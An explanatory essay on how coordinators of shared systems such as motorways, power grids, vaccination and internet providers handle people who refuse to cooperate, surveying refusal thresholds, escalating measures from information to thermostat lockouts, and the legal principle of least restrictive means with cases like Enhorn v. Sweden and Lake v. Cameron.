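*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports tests on a circular track with one specially equipped car among 21 ordinary ones. In one test, a human drove the equipped car and deliberately damped the stop-and-go wave. Average fuel use fell from 21.8 to 17.9 litres per 100 kilometres, or about 18%. When the driver resumed normal driving, the wave returned and fuel use rose to 21.6 litres. The other 21 drivers, more than 95% of the total, did not have to cooperate.

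This is easier on a circular track with a single lane and no exits than on a real road, so in November 2022 researchers put 100 controlled cars into the morning traffic on the I-24 motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. According to *CIRCLES*, the project's final report, the cars made up over 2% of the traffic around them. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes how a central planner sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network, and software in each car adjusted its cruise control.

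*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) compared the traffic in front of one of these cars with the traffic behind it. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car, speeds varied half as much as they did ahead, although the waves began to reappear after about 600 metres. The test involved one car in one lane on one morning, so it does not show what a whole fleet would achieve.

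The latest estimate of the potential gain comes from *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), which uses nine weeks of rush-hour data from the same motorway. The researchers reconstructed cars' journeys from measured speeds, then calculated a smoother version of each that covered the same distance in the same time. They estimated that smoothing every journey would cut passenger cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and that the potential reduction for trucks was roughly twice as large. They note that waves on the circular track were about ten times as dense as on real roads, so results from the track may not carry over.

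These percentages assume that every journey is smoothed. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) likewise estimates that smoother driving in cities would cut emissions by 11% to 22% if everyone adopted it. A coordinator cannot work out how much benefit is lost when one driver refuses by dividing such a total by the number of drivers. If one steady car can smooth the traffic for hundreds of metres behind it, the first few cars to join probably contribute much more than the last few.

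Drivers can, however, interfere with smoothing as well as decline to take part. Damping a wave completely may require a gap of up to 320 metres, and Ji and colleagues point out that in earlier field experiments other drivers moved into the gaps or followed the controlled car too closely. Smoothing can still work when many drivers ignore it, but it tolerates fewer who cut in.

### Systems with a cliff

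Vaccination has a much sharper limit. Epidemiologists use *R*₀ for the average number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case leads to *R*₀(1 − *p*) new ones. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which requires

*p* > 1 − 1/*R*₀.

Estimates of *R*₀ for measles, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, commonly range from 12 to 18. This puts the herd immunity threshold between about 92% and 94%, so measles can spread widely once more than about 6% to 8% of people lack immunity.

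Close to the threshold, a small increase in refusal makes outbreaks much larger. If *R*₀ is 15 and 5% of people are not immune, each case leads to 0.75 others on average, and one infected traveller causes an outbreak of about 4 cases, including their own. At 6% the average is 10 cases, and at 6.6% it is 100. Above 6.7%, the outbreak can keep growing until too few people are left to infect.

People who refuse the vaccine share this small margin with people who cannot have it, such as young babies, and with people in whom it fails. If the vaccine protects 97% of those who get it, the margin shrinks to roughly 3% to 5% of the population. Even if the country as a whole is well above the threshold, each case could infect three others in a school where a fifth of the pupils are unprotected.

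A grid that is short of reserve has a similar limit, but its position changes from day to day. Take again the utility with 62,500 homes to call on, each able to save one kilowatt. Its tolerance is

1 − shortfall / (homes × saving per home).

If the shortfall is 50 MW, 20% of the households can refuse without causing an outage. If another power plant fails and the shortfall reaches 60 MW, only 4% can refuse. At 65 MW, there would be an outage even if every household complied, so overriding every refusal would only reduce the number of homes cut off.

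Suppose the shortfall stays at 50 MW and 21% of the households refuse. The utility is then 625 kW short, and operators may have to cut off a block of 1,000 homes. If 30% refuse, it is 6,250 kW short and operators need to cut off four such blocks, assuming each frees 2,000 kW. Losses on this grid rise in steps as long as operators or automatic load shedding act in time. If they don't, the grid can collapse and everyone may lose power.

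Infected routers can also cause a sudden failure once their number passes a threshold, though not necessarily in the network they belong to. Suppose 10,000 routers each send 10 megabits per second to a hospital whose connection can carry 10 gigabits per second. Any 1,000 of them are enough to fill it, so the hospital stays offline until more than 9,000 owners have cleaned their routers. The internet provider may not notice strain on its own network, so a coordinator that measured tolerance only by that network's performance would miss the harm.

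### How many people turn their thermostats back

A utility can often make up for refusal by enrolling more homes. If 15% of households refuse, about 117,650 homes (100,000 / 0.85) deliver as much as 100,000 that all cooperate. The utility can then leave the holdouts alone for the cost of recruiting and paying another 17,650 homes.

That calculation assumes that a 15% refusal rate reduces the benefit by 15%, but the loss may be larger. People may be most likely to refuse during the hottest hours, when the savings matter most. If the 15% who refuse would have supplied a quarter of the savings at the peak, the utility needs about 133,000 homes instead of 117,650. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* points out that turning a thermostat back can also increase the load on the grid unexpectedly. This may happen because an air conditioner that has been held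 back runs harder once its owner chooses a cooler setting. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* warns that a utility that ignores such refusals could greatly overestimate its programme's value to the grid.

Measured refusal rates vary considerably between programmes. Studies usually call a customer's refusal an "override", but "opt-out" avoids confusion with an override by the coordinator.

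| Programme | Opt-outs |
|---|---|
| US pilot, summer events | 13% |
| US pilot, winter events | 6% |
| National Grid pilot, three-hour event | 10% |
| National Grid pilot, eight-hour event | Up to 30% |

The seasonal figures come from *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), which also found average savings of 0.94 kW per home in summer and 1.9 kW in winter. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) gives the National Grid figures, from a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts.

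The National Grid figures suggest that refusal depends heavily on what the utility asks for. To save 100 MW for eight hours at one kilowatt per home, a utility facing 30% opt-outs needs about 143,000 homes. It could instead divide the eight hours among three groups and ask each for less than three hours. At 10% opt-outs, each group would need about 111,000 homes, or 333,000 in all. The utility would have to recruit more than twice as many households, but each would give up much less comfort and a much smaller share would refuse.

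Discomfort also affects how quickly people adjust their thermostats. Using data from 27,764 thermostats, *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* found that people who changed the setting by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, while those who changed it by 8°F took about 15. A utility that cools homes too little may therefore lose part of its savings before the peak arrives.

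Few people opt out compared with the number who never join. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that 13.6% of 112,983 households with ecobee thermostats had joined the company's eco+ programme, which lets utilities adjust their settings. At that rate, a utility would need about 865,000 homes with suitable thermostats to enrol 117,650. Some of the other households have not refused, because they live where no utility offers a programme. But a utility that wants more capacity may find it easier to enrol some of these households than to overcome the objections of the few who joined and then objected.

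A utility also has to measure refusal correctly, which is harder when it appeals to the general public instead of enrolled homes. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) studies a request to save energy for heating in Michigan by comparing thermostats there with those in other states. It also checks whether people switched the furnace off, and uses motion sensors to see whether they were home. These checks are needed because a household that ignored the request and one that turned off its furnace and went to stay with relatives may both have left the temperature setting unchanged.

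## Ways to constrain a refuser, from advice to lockout

When more people refuse than a shared system can absorb, the coordinator can explain the shortage better, raise evening prices, or let people who cooperate charge their cars first, all without taking control of anyone's thermostat. These measures differ in how much a person loses and in whether the person can still refuse and accept the consequences.

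### Eight measures

The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Example | Usual duration | Reach | Can the person still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A text message about a shortage | Moments | None | Yes, at no cost |
| Price | A toll or a higher evening rate | Hours | Money | Yes, by paying |
| Default setting | A car charger that waits until midnight unless its owner changes it | Until the owner changes it | One device | Yes, by changing it |
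| Lower priority | Refusers' cars charge last | Hours | Time | Yes, by waiting longer |
| Reduced service | A 2 kW limit on a home | Hours or days | Everything in the home that uses power | Only below the limit |
| Temporary exclusion | Cutting an infected connection off from most of the internet | Hours to weeks | Work, shopping, contact with other people | No, except by going elsewhere |
| Remote operation | A utility raises a thermostat | Hours | Inside the home | Yes, by turning it back |
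| Lockout | A thermostat that the household cannot turn down | Hours | Inside the home, and the body if it gets hot | No |

A coordinator can end any of these constraints within minutes, but it can't always undo the harm they caused. Refunding a toll fully repays the driver, but restoring an internet connection doesn't give back a lost day's work, and unlocking a thermostat doesn't cure someone who has already fallen ill from the heat.

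The order is only a rough guide, because severity also depends on how long a measure lasts or how much it charges. Most people would rather have their thermostat locked for ten minutes than pay a $500 toll, and a price that a rich household barely notices can leave a poor one with no real choice. Remote operation comes late in the list because it controls devices inside the home. It is milder than exclusion in one respect, since the person can turn the thermostat back as long as the controls still work.

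Giving people information or setting prices doesn't override their refusal, because they can still refuse and at most have to pay for it. Setting a default doesn't override anyone either when the coordinator first does it. But if a household turns its thermostat back down and the utility raises it again, the utility is acting against the household's current refusal, even though it hasn't locked the thermostat.

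### Raising the pressure one junction at a time

A coordinator that has to try milder measures first can automate part of the escalation, as the token scheme that Li and colleagues designed for drivers does. In their model, a driver considering their preferred road weighs the tokens already lost as well as the next deduction, so the pressure grows with each deviation.

Suppose the driver from the earlier example faces the same costs at every junction, 12 units for the detour and 10 for the preferred road, and pays two tokens for each deviation. The table compares a driver who counts each token as one unit of cost with a stubborn driver who counts it as a tenth of a unit.

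| Junction | Tokens already lost | Chance that the ordinary driver complies | Chance that the stubborn driver complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 14% |
| Second | 2 | 88% | 17% |
| Third | 4 | 98% | 20% |

The planner doesn't know in advance how sensitive a driver is, so Li and colleagues use a method from control theory. It corrects the model as drivers make their choices and adjusts the deductions to raise compliance to a target.

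Real drivers may not respond to past losses this way. The tokens a driver has lost are gone whichever road the driver takes next, so a driver who thinks it through should care only about the next deduction. Compliance would then stay at 50% at every junction, and the planner would have to threaten to deduct four tokens instead of two to reach 88%. Some drivers might also become angrier with each deduction and comply less.

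Li and colleagues note that ordinary tolls tend to favour wealthier drivers. Tokens avoid this if drivers cannot buy them, because a rich driver then runs out as quickly as a poor one. But charging real money once a driver's tokens run out would bring the unfairness back for the people who refuse most.

### Making disobedience impossible

Criminal law mostly works by forbidding an act, leaving people able to do it, and punishing some of those who do. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, calls this method "fiat" and contrasts it with "structure", which changes people's surroundings to make the act harder. If post offices collected letters in open wicker baskets, a legislature could threaten mail thieves with prison or require steel boxes.

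Some structural measures, such as speed cameras, only make offenders easier to catch. Others obstruct the act itself, such as a speed governor that prevents a car from going above a set speed. A lockout works like the governor, while a penalty for turning a thermostat back works like the camera.

Cheng argues that penalties work badly against minor offences that ordinary people commit all the time. The police can't catch more than a few offenders, and very heavy penalties for those few seem unjust. Raising the penalty also does less to deter people than raising the chance of being caught. When nearly everyone breaks a rule, officers can choose whom to punish, and they may choose unfairly, whereas a speed governor slows all drivers equally. A 1999 survey by the US Department of Justice found that police ticketed about 52% of the white drivers they stopped, compared with 60% of black drivers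 and 66% of Hispanic drivers.

Income tax shows how well structure can work. Employers withhold tax from wages, and Americans pay a much larger share of the tax they owe on wages than on income with no withholding or third-party reporting.

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses "impossibility structures" to mean government mandates that make a crime practically impossible for everyone. Besides preventing the harm, they spare people the investigation, trial and imprisonment that would have followed. Rich distinguishes them from measures against people a court has already judged. For example, a judge may order a convicted drunk driver to fit a lock that stops the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The conviction justifies that order, but it can't justify putting the same lock in every new car.

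One objection is that a free person should be able to disobey a law and take the punishment. Cheng concedes that no design can answer this, because the point of a speed governor is to remove that choice. He replies that penalties already take away a good deal of freedom, through police discretion and discriminatory enforcement, so structural constraints may still leave people freer overall. That is a fair reply when the alternative is a speed limit that police enforce at random. It is a much weaker argument for a thermostat lockout, because a utility can read every meter and charge every refuser the same published fee.

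Mistakes are another problem. A 50 mph limit stops some people from driving safely at 60, but a driver with a dying passenger can break it and explain afterwards. A speed governor that enforces the same limit can't take the passenger into account. Rich points out that most crimes depend partly on what the person intended or on circumstances that a device can't measure well, so a device that prevents the crime will usually stop some lawful acts too.

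The device could ask for more information, but this has drawbacks. Rich thinks that making people do something is generally more intrusive than stopping them, so a lock that requires the driver to blow into a tube is worse than one that senses alcohol in the air. It would be similarly intrusive to make a family prove each evening that it had a baby before it could cool the bedroom. Once a device collects such information, companies and officials are also tempted to use it for something else.

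People may also object less to a rule they don't notice. Enforcing an unpopular law produces angry defendants, protests and calls for repeal, whereas a limit inside a machine may produce none of these. Cheng acknowledges this risk and recommends more openness and public participation. But people do protest when the limit is obvious. In the 1970s the US government briefly required new cars to have a lock that kept them from starting until the driver buckled up. Public outcry led Congress to ban the requirement.

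The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the broader approach "technological management". In *Law Technology and Society*, he describes it as managing risks by preventing actions that would otherwise be subject only to rules, or by removing people from the process altogether. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes how regulators came to see technology as a tool that could support or replace legal rules.

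In an earlier article, *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asks whether the philosopher Lon Fuller's principles of legality can apply to such a system. Fuller thought laws should, among other things, be public, clear and possible to obey. A utility could satisfy part of this by publishing exactly when it locks thermostats and for how long.

The relationship between a rule and the person who has to follow it would be harder to preserve. *Legal Regulation and Technological Management* (2024) starts from the idea that law governs through rules, so people must be able to understand them. A locked thermostat works just as well on someone who has never heard of the shortage. A person who understands a rule can also see that it doesn't fit their case and argue for an exception, but with a locked thermostat, that helps only if someone at the utility is listening.

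Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* reports his view that perfect prevention, or making a crime impossible to commit, is permissible for strict-liability crimes, which do not depend on what the offender was thinking. He opposes it for most other crimes because it threatens freedom of thought, though he denies that anyone has a right to commit crimes.

Drawing more than 2 kW during an emergency would fit the strict-liability group well, since a meter can measure it and nobody's motives matter. But Cheng and Rich discuss conduct that a legislature has already forbidden. A household that declines a utility's request has usually broken no law, so the utility can't rely on the argument that nobody has a right to break the law. It first has to show that the household had a duty to comply.

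A system can also compromise between penalizing refusal and making it impossible. Cheng suggests giving a speed governor an emergency switch that disables it and alerts the police. A thermostat could have a similar button that unlocks it and records each use. The household could cool the baby's room immediately and explain later, and the utility would still discourage people from using the button without a reason.

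### Speed limiters in Europe and the United States

Under EU Regulation 2019/2144, every new car registered in the European Union since July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance, which identifies the speed limit from road signs, maps or both. Depending on the model, the car warns a speeding driver with a sound or vibration, pushes the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, or reduces its own speed. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, or switch it off until the next time the car starts. In the classification above, it combines information with a default setting.

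Some US states have begun to apply a much stricter limiter to far fewer people. A Virginia law in force since July 2026 lets courts order drivers with serious speeding convictions to use one, and a Washington State law for drivers who lose their licences for speeding takes effect in 2029. These limiters keep the car to roughly the posted limit and allow at most a restricted override for emergencies. Many of these drivers would otherwise be barred from driving, so the limiter can be the milder measure.

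Europe therefore applies a weak constraint to all drivers, while these states reserve a strong one for drivers who have already shown they are dangerous. Neither is an impossibility structure by Rich's definition, because European drivers can still speed and the American limiters depend on a finding about the particular driver. A grid coordinator could copy both, with a default that any household can change and a lockout only for households that have done something to justify it.

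Twenty years ago, Cheng thought it was politically infeasible to require a speed limiter in every American car, partly because drivers feel entitled to a fair chance of getting away with speeding. Courts have sometimes sided with drivers. In 1977 New York's highest court held that a driver could lawfully warn others of a speed trap by radio, but in 1997 it upheld a finding against a cyclist who had shouted a warning about police watching a suspected drug den.

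Cheng also describes practical drawbacks of a fixed governor. Where the limit is 55 mph, a driver overtaking a car doing 48 could go only 7 mph faster, and so would spend a long time on the wrong side of a two-lane road. A milder option is an alarm that keeps sounding until the driver slows down. Cameras reduce speeding without modifying the car. In British Columbia, the share of drivers speeding near camera sites fell from 66% to 40%. Two in five drivers were still speeding, so penalties would not be enough for a system that needs nearly everyone to comply.

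### E-mail compared with quarantine

The best evidence on whether a warning is enough comes from a study of people like the router owner. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that has several million customers. Some customers' devices were infected with Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected equipment such as cameras and routers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned infected customers to be e-mailed, quarantined or given no notice for two weeks.

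Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, including banks, webmail and sources of clean-up tools. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. The provider also emailed them the same text. They could restore their connection at once by filling in a form about what they had done. Customers who were quarantined twice more within 30 days had to ask the provider's staff instead. The provider automatically released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days.

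| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| E-mail only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if they saw no further sign of infection for another 21 days. Quarantine clearly made a difference, but the e-mail had no detectable effect.

But most of the quarantined customers would have been clean within two weeks anyway, many of them because restarting a device removes Mirai. Going by these figures, of every 100 customers a provider quarantines, about 74 would have got rid of the infection without any notice, 18 do so because of the quarantine, and 8 remain infected. The argument for quarantine is therefore stronger when speed matters, such as when customers' devices are attacking a hospital. After five days, 88% of the quarantined customers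 were clean, compared with 60% of those who received no notice.

But customers may not have had to lose their connection. When Çetin and colleagues interviewed some of them, all 18 from this quarantine group remembered reading the notice, compared with 6 of the 16 who had just received an e-mail. Others had missed the e-mail or suspected a scam. Quarantine may have worked largely because nobody could overlook it. The experiment didn't test a phone call or a warning page that customers could click past, so we can't tell whether an unmissable notice would have worked as well without disconnecting anyone.

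Once customers noticed, many acted effectively without understanding the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about four in ten disconnected a device, and even among those who ran a scanner, 90% were free of the infection within two weeks. Telling customers to unplug the camera may do more good than accurately explaining the malware.

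Quarantine also caused problems for customers and providers. Of the 76 customers interviewed across the study, 9 were dissatisfied or angry, and the harshest critics ran small businesses from home. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, 18 told the provider they couldn't work and 5 threatened to cancel their contracts. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who only got an e-mail. The provider pays for those calls, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whom the infected devices would have attacked. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, likewise describes quarantine as effective but costly.

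The provider also never quarantined business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. The business customers' devices stayed infected for a median of 198 hours, three times as long as those of ordinary customers who received no notice. Whether a customer lost their connection thus depended on their contract, even though an infected device is as dangerous in an office as in a home.

### Short exclusions in a resource game

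The quarantine let people back in as soon as they said they had dealt with the problem. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that short exclusions can keep people cooperating. In the study, 640 people played an online game in groups of four for real money.

Each group starts with a pool of 200 units. In every round, a planner divides some or all of the pool among the players, who choose how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, though the pool cannot exceed 200. If the planner gives each player 50, the pool refills completely as long as each returns about 36, so everyone can keep about 14 per round. If one player keeps all 50, the others must return nearly 48 each to refill the pool, which leaves them with about 2 each.

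The researchers compared an AI planner with three hand-made rules. One gave everybody an equal share, one gave shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and one mixed the two. Each of the four planners ran 40 groups of four people, so 160 people played under the AI.

| Planner | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
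| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | About 35% |

Equal shares reward free riders, and most games that used them collapsed. Proportional shares punish free riders too harshly, because players who return nothing get nothing in the next round and then have nothing to return. A single selfish choice therefore excludes them for good, and often only one player was left in these games.

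The researchers built neural networks that imitated human players, then trained the AI planner on them to maximise the players' total earnings. The planner learned to adjust how generously it gave to the size of the pool. It often cut off players who returned little, but only briefly. In the games with real people, players earned about 150% more in total than under proportional shares, the best hand-made rule. Their earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional shares. It was lower still under equal shares, but mainly because everyone earned so little.

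Koster and colleagues then studied the planner's choices and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule performed about as well as the planner and was more popular with players. So a coordinator that uses AI to find a good policy may not need AI to run it, and people may accept sanctions more readily when they understand how the sanctions work.

Results from a game like this apply only partly to a power grid. A player who is cut off loses a few rounds of earnings, but a household without power in a heatwave may be in danger. The planner also never interferes with what a player has decided to keep, so the experiment compares ways of withholding benefits and does not test a lockout. Exclusion affects the resource differently too. The game's pool grows only from what players return, so the planner needs excluded players back. On a grid, disconnecting a household frees capacity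 immediately, which could give a coordinator a reason to keep it disconnected for longer. The AI also differed from the hand-made rules in more than the length of its exclusions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to that alone.

The groups were also small, and all players started in the same position. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated a larger population in which people share overlapping pools with their neighbours and some have many more neighbours than others. Cooperation fell to almost nothing under equal shares and to about half under proportional shares, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained planner brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. No humans took part, so the results show only what happens if people behave as the model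 assumes.

In this simulation, people whose resources fall below a minimum cannot cooperate even if they want to. Oin and colleagues found that a good planner had to protect people with few neighbours from this trap, but could tie rewards more closely to contributions for people with a moderate number of neighbours. The same trap exists outside the simulation. A tenant who uses the money for a fan to pay air-conditioning fines will find it even harder to turn the air conditioning down in the next heatwave.

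## Least restrictive means

A coordinator needs a rule for choosing between a text message, a toll and a lockout. Courts and ethicists who deal with infectious disease and mental illness often use the rule of *least restrictive means*, which permits a constraint only if no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. The rule leaves open who has to look for the milder measure and what happens if nobody has built one.

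### Seven years of orders against one man

The leading European case concerns Eie Enhorn, a Swede who learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had already infected a young man without knowing it. On 1 September a county medical officer gave him instructions. He had to tell sexual partners and any doctors or dentists who treated him about the infection, use a condom, and avoid drinking so much that it impaired his judgment. He could not donate blood, organs or sperm. He also had to see his physician again and keep appointments with the medical officer.

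Enhorn kept four appointments that autumn and the officer visited him at home twice, but he missed five other appointments in October and November. In February 1995 the officer asked a court to isolate him, arguing that he would not change his behaviour without seeing a psychiatrist, which he refused to do. On 16 February the court ordered up to three months' isolation in a hospital. He didn't report there, so the police took him in a month later.

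He ran away five times, once for two years, and the courts kept extending the orders by six months at a time. In December 2001 a court refused another extension because nobody knew where he was or how he was behaving. The orders had been in force for almost seven years, and he had spent about a year and a half of that time confined.

In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Sweden had violated Enhorn's right to liberty. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to detain people to prevent the spread of infectious diseases, and paragraph 44 of the judgment sets two criteria for doing so. The spread of the disease must be dangerous to public health or safety. Detention must also be the last resort, meaning that the authorities have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. States lose the power to detain someone when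 these criteria are no longer met.

HIV clearly met the first criterion. To meet the second, Sweden pointed to voluntary measures it had tried between September 1994 and February 1995. But it could not give any example of a milder measure it had considered after 16 February 1995, while the orders were in force. The court also found that the orders had lasted too long to strike a fair balance with Enhorn's liberty, and awarded him €12,000.

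The facts suggest Sweden could have tried milder measures. The medical officer thought Enhorn needed a psychiatrist, but nobody instructed Enhorn to get psychiatric treatment, give up alcohol or get treatment for his drinking. Judge Jean-Paul Costa agreed with the result but complained that the judgment didn't identify the milder measures. He also found Sweden's conduct contradictory, asking why the authorities made so little effort to find Enhorn if he was so dangerous, and why they kept extending the order if he had infected nobody since 1994.

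Much of Enhorn's refusal to cooperate consisted of missing appointments. While at large in 1995 and 1996, he also failed three times to tell medical staff about the virus, but the court found no evidence that he had infected anyone or had sex without a condom during those years. A coordinator could also mistake uncooperative people for dangerous ones. A household that ignores every message and unplugs its smart thermostat may be using very little power.

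### Who has to look for alternatives

In 1962, a policeman found Catherine Lake, who was sixty, wandering in Washington, D.C. Psychiatrists diagnosed a brain disease associated with ageing, and she was committed to Saint Elizabeths, a mental hospital with about 8,000 patients. One psychiatrist testified that she was no danger to others and that a nursing home would be acceptable. The trial court denied her application for release but said she could apply again if she showed that other facilities were available.

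In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court. A new statute let courts order an alternative course of treatment, and the majority read this as including a duty to explore the alternatives. Lake did not have to find them herself, because she had no way of knowing what was available, while the government knew or could find out. The majority suggested considering an identity card, home nursing, day care, foster care or welfare payments for private care.

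The court decided *Catherine Lake v. Dale C. Cameron* by five votes to four. Warren Burger dissented, arguing that courts are not equipped to survey a city's social services and that a person who challenges their confinement should have to show that a better alternative exists. He also thought it would be folly to send a confused woman back onto the streets with an identity card.

Burger's first objection is much weaker against a coordinator than against a court. A utility already knows which other homes it could call on, how much each usually saves and what it would have to pay them. A household that refuses knows none of this, but it does know its own circumstances, such as whether there is a baby in the bedroom. It would be reasonable for the utility to look for alternatives on the grid and for the household to explain its circumstances.

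In Lake's case, the search found no alternative. Walsh (1967), the trial judge in *Lake v. Cameron*, heard from hospital, health and welfare officials and concluded that she needed constant supervision, which no other facility available to her in the District could provide. Walsh wrote that the inquiry had shown that alternatives were needed, but not that any were available, and Lake stayed in Saint Elizabeths.

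Lake was mainly a danger to herself, and under Mill's principle that would not justify constraining a competent holdout. But the statute also covered people likely to injure others, and the government would have been just as able to look for alternatives in their cases.

New York City made more systematic use of milder measures in the 1990s, after tuberculosis returned. Under a revised health code, the city could order patients to have an examination, complete their treatment, or take each dose in front of a health worker (directly observed therapy). It could also detain patients, including some who were no longer infectious but seemed likely to stop treatment too early. In the two years from April 1993, fewer than 4% of more than 8,000 patients received any such order, and the city detained about 2%. Officials seem to have used detention sparingly, but these figures don't show that every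 detention was necessary.

England already has a version of the rule. The Mental Health Act 1983 allows detention for treatment only if doctors cannot provide the treatment otherwise, and its code of practice tells staff to use the least restrictive option. The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law in December 2025, would strengthen this. It requires the code to include a principle of "least restriction", which means minimising restrictions on liberty as far as public safety and the patient's own safety and wellbeing allow. To detain someone for treatment, doctors would have to show that serious harm may result without treatment, that the treatment is necessary given the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm, that it "cannot be provided unless the patient is detained", and that appropriate treatment is available.

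By June 2026 neither the new principle nor the new grounds for detention had come into force. *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists the few provisions that had taken effect by February, all of which deal with other matters. In an answer titled *Mental Health Act 2025*, the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026) said that the government's priority for the year was to revise the code. NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, expects the reforms to take about a decade, depending on government spending, so that services have time to train staff and develop. The stricter rule therefore depends partly on alternatives that England has not yet built.

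### Comparing measures that work equally well

In an influential framework, the ethicist James Childress and colleagues (2002) set five conditions for public health measures that infringe on liberty, privacy or other moral considerations: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. Allen and Selgelid (2017) argue in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* that necessity and least infringement are the same condition.

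"Necessary" can't mean "the only way to reach a goal", because there is nearly always another way, even if it is worse. If paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as detaining them, detention is unnecessary because a less harmful measure would do. It fails the test of least infringement for the same reason.

Allen and Selgelid argue that a large enough difference in degree can amount to a difference in kind, so the two conditions can't be kept apart by saying that necessity concerns the kind of measure and least infringement its degree. For example, a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks, which would raise the price of a drink to about $30,000, is effectively a ban. A kind of measure that is usually milder can also be worse in a particular case. A tax that applied only in poor neighbourhoods might be more objectionable than a national ban because it would be less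 fair. A coordinator therefore can't just work down a standard list of measures.

The condition also ranks measures only when they are equally effective. In Allen and Selgelid's example, an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of cost, while quarantine produces 20 units of benefit for 10 of cost. Education produces five times as much benefit per unit of cost, but the condition does not rank it above quarantine, because its total benefit is only half as large.

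Whether two measures are equally effective depends on the aim. Take again the utility that is 625 kW short because 21% of the homes it called have refused. It has three options:

| Measure | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Pay a bonus to refusers who change their minds | 300 kW |
| Call 500 more enrolled homes, of which 79% comply | 395 kW |
| Lock the thermostats of 1,000 refusers | 1,000 kW |

The bonus or the extra calls alone would leave the utility short, but together they would save 695 kW. If the aim is to prevent an outage tonight, this combination works as well as the lockout, so the lockout is not the least restrictive means. The rule doesn't exclude the lockout if the aim is to reduce demand as much as possible, because the lockout reduces it more. A coordinator should therefore state its aim before comparing measures, and should compare combinations as well as single measures.

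### How much safety to aim for

Savulescu (2023) points out in *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic* that the rule doesn't determine how strict to be when stricter measures save more lives. Banning all contact with friends and family during a pandemic would save more people than limiting it. If the goal is simply to prevent deaths, ever harsher restrictions could count as the least restrictive way to achieve it.

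The same problem can arise on a grid because forecasts are uncertain, even though savings beyond the actual shortfall don't prevent any more outages. Suppose a utility expects a 5% chance of an outage with voluntary measures alone, 2% if it locks 1,000 thermostats and 1% if it locks 10,000. If nothing milder works as well, each option is the least restrictive way to reach its level of risk, so the utility could justify the largest lockout just by choosing 1% as its goal. A fixed, public limit on acceptable risk would prevent it from doing this during an emergency, though whether a given reduction in risk is worth the lost liberty is a matter of proportionality.

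Savulescu proposes restricting only some people. According to a model from 2020, restricting people over 50 would have saved more than 400,000 lives in the UK compared with doing nothing. A general lockdown would have saved more lives, but it would also have restricted younger people, who had much less to gain. Savulescu thinks governments may impose such burdens only when they amount to an "easy rescue", in which people give up little and others benefit greatly.

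This argument also affects whom a coordinator should ask first. Savulescu adapts an example from Parfit in which wounded men in a desert need water. Suppose they need 1,000 pints, 9,000 people have two pints each, and another 1,000 have five each. It seems fairer to take one pint from each person who has five. A utility could likewise turn to a data centre with full fuel tanks or a house with a charged battery before a family with one air conditioner. The users with backup power can help with less hardship, though they have not necessarily done anything wrong.

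### Alternatives that nobody built

New York missed many chances to avoid detaining tuberculosis patients. Smith (2024), in *Cause for coercion*, draws on Richard Coker's history of the epidemic. Officials had failed to act on rising infection rates, disregarded experts to save money, and neglected the people most in need of care. Smith asks whether a government may use coercion that would have been unnecessary if it had acted earlier.

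The philosopher Daniel Schwartz gives a reason to think it may not. If someone deliberately destroys their own escape route and then has to kill an attacker to survive, killing is the only defence left. Schwartz argues that the defender has still violated the requirement of necessity, because we should also look at the earlier choice that removed the alternative.

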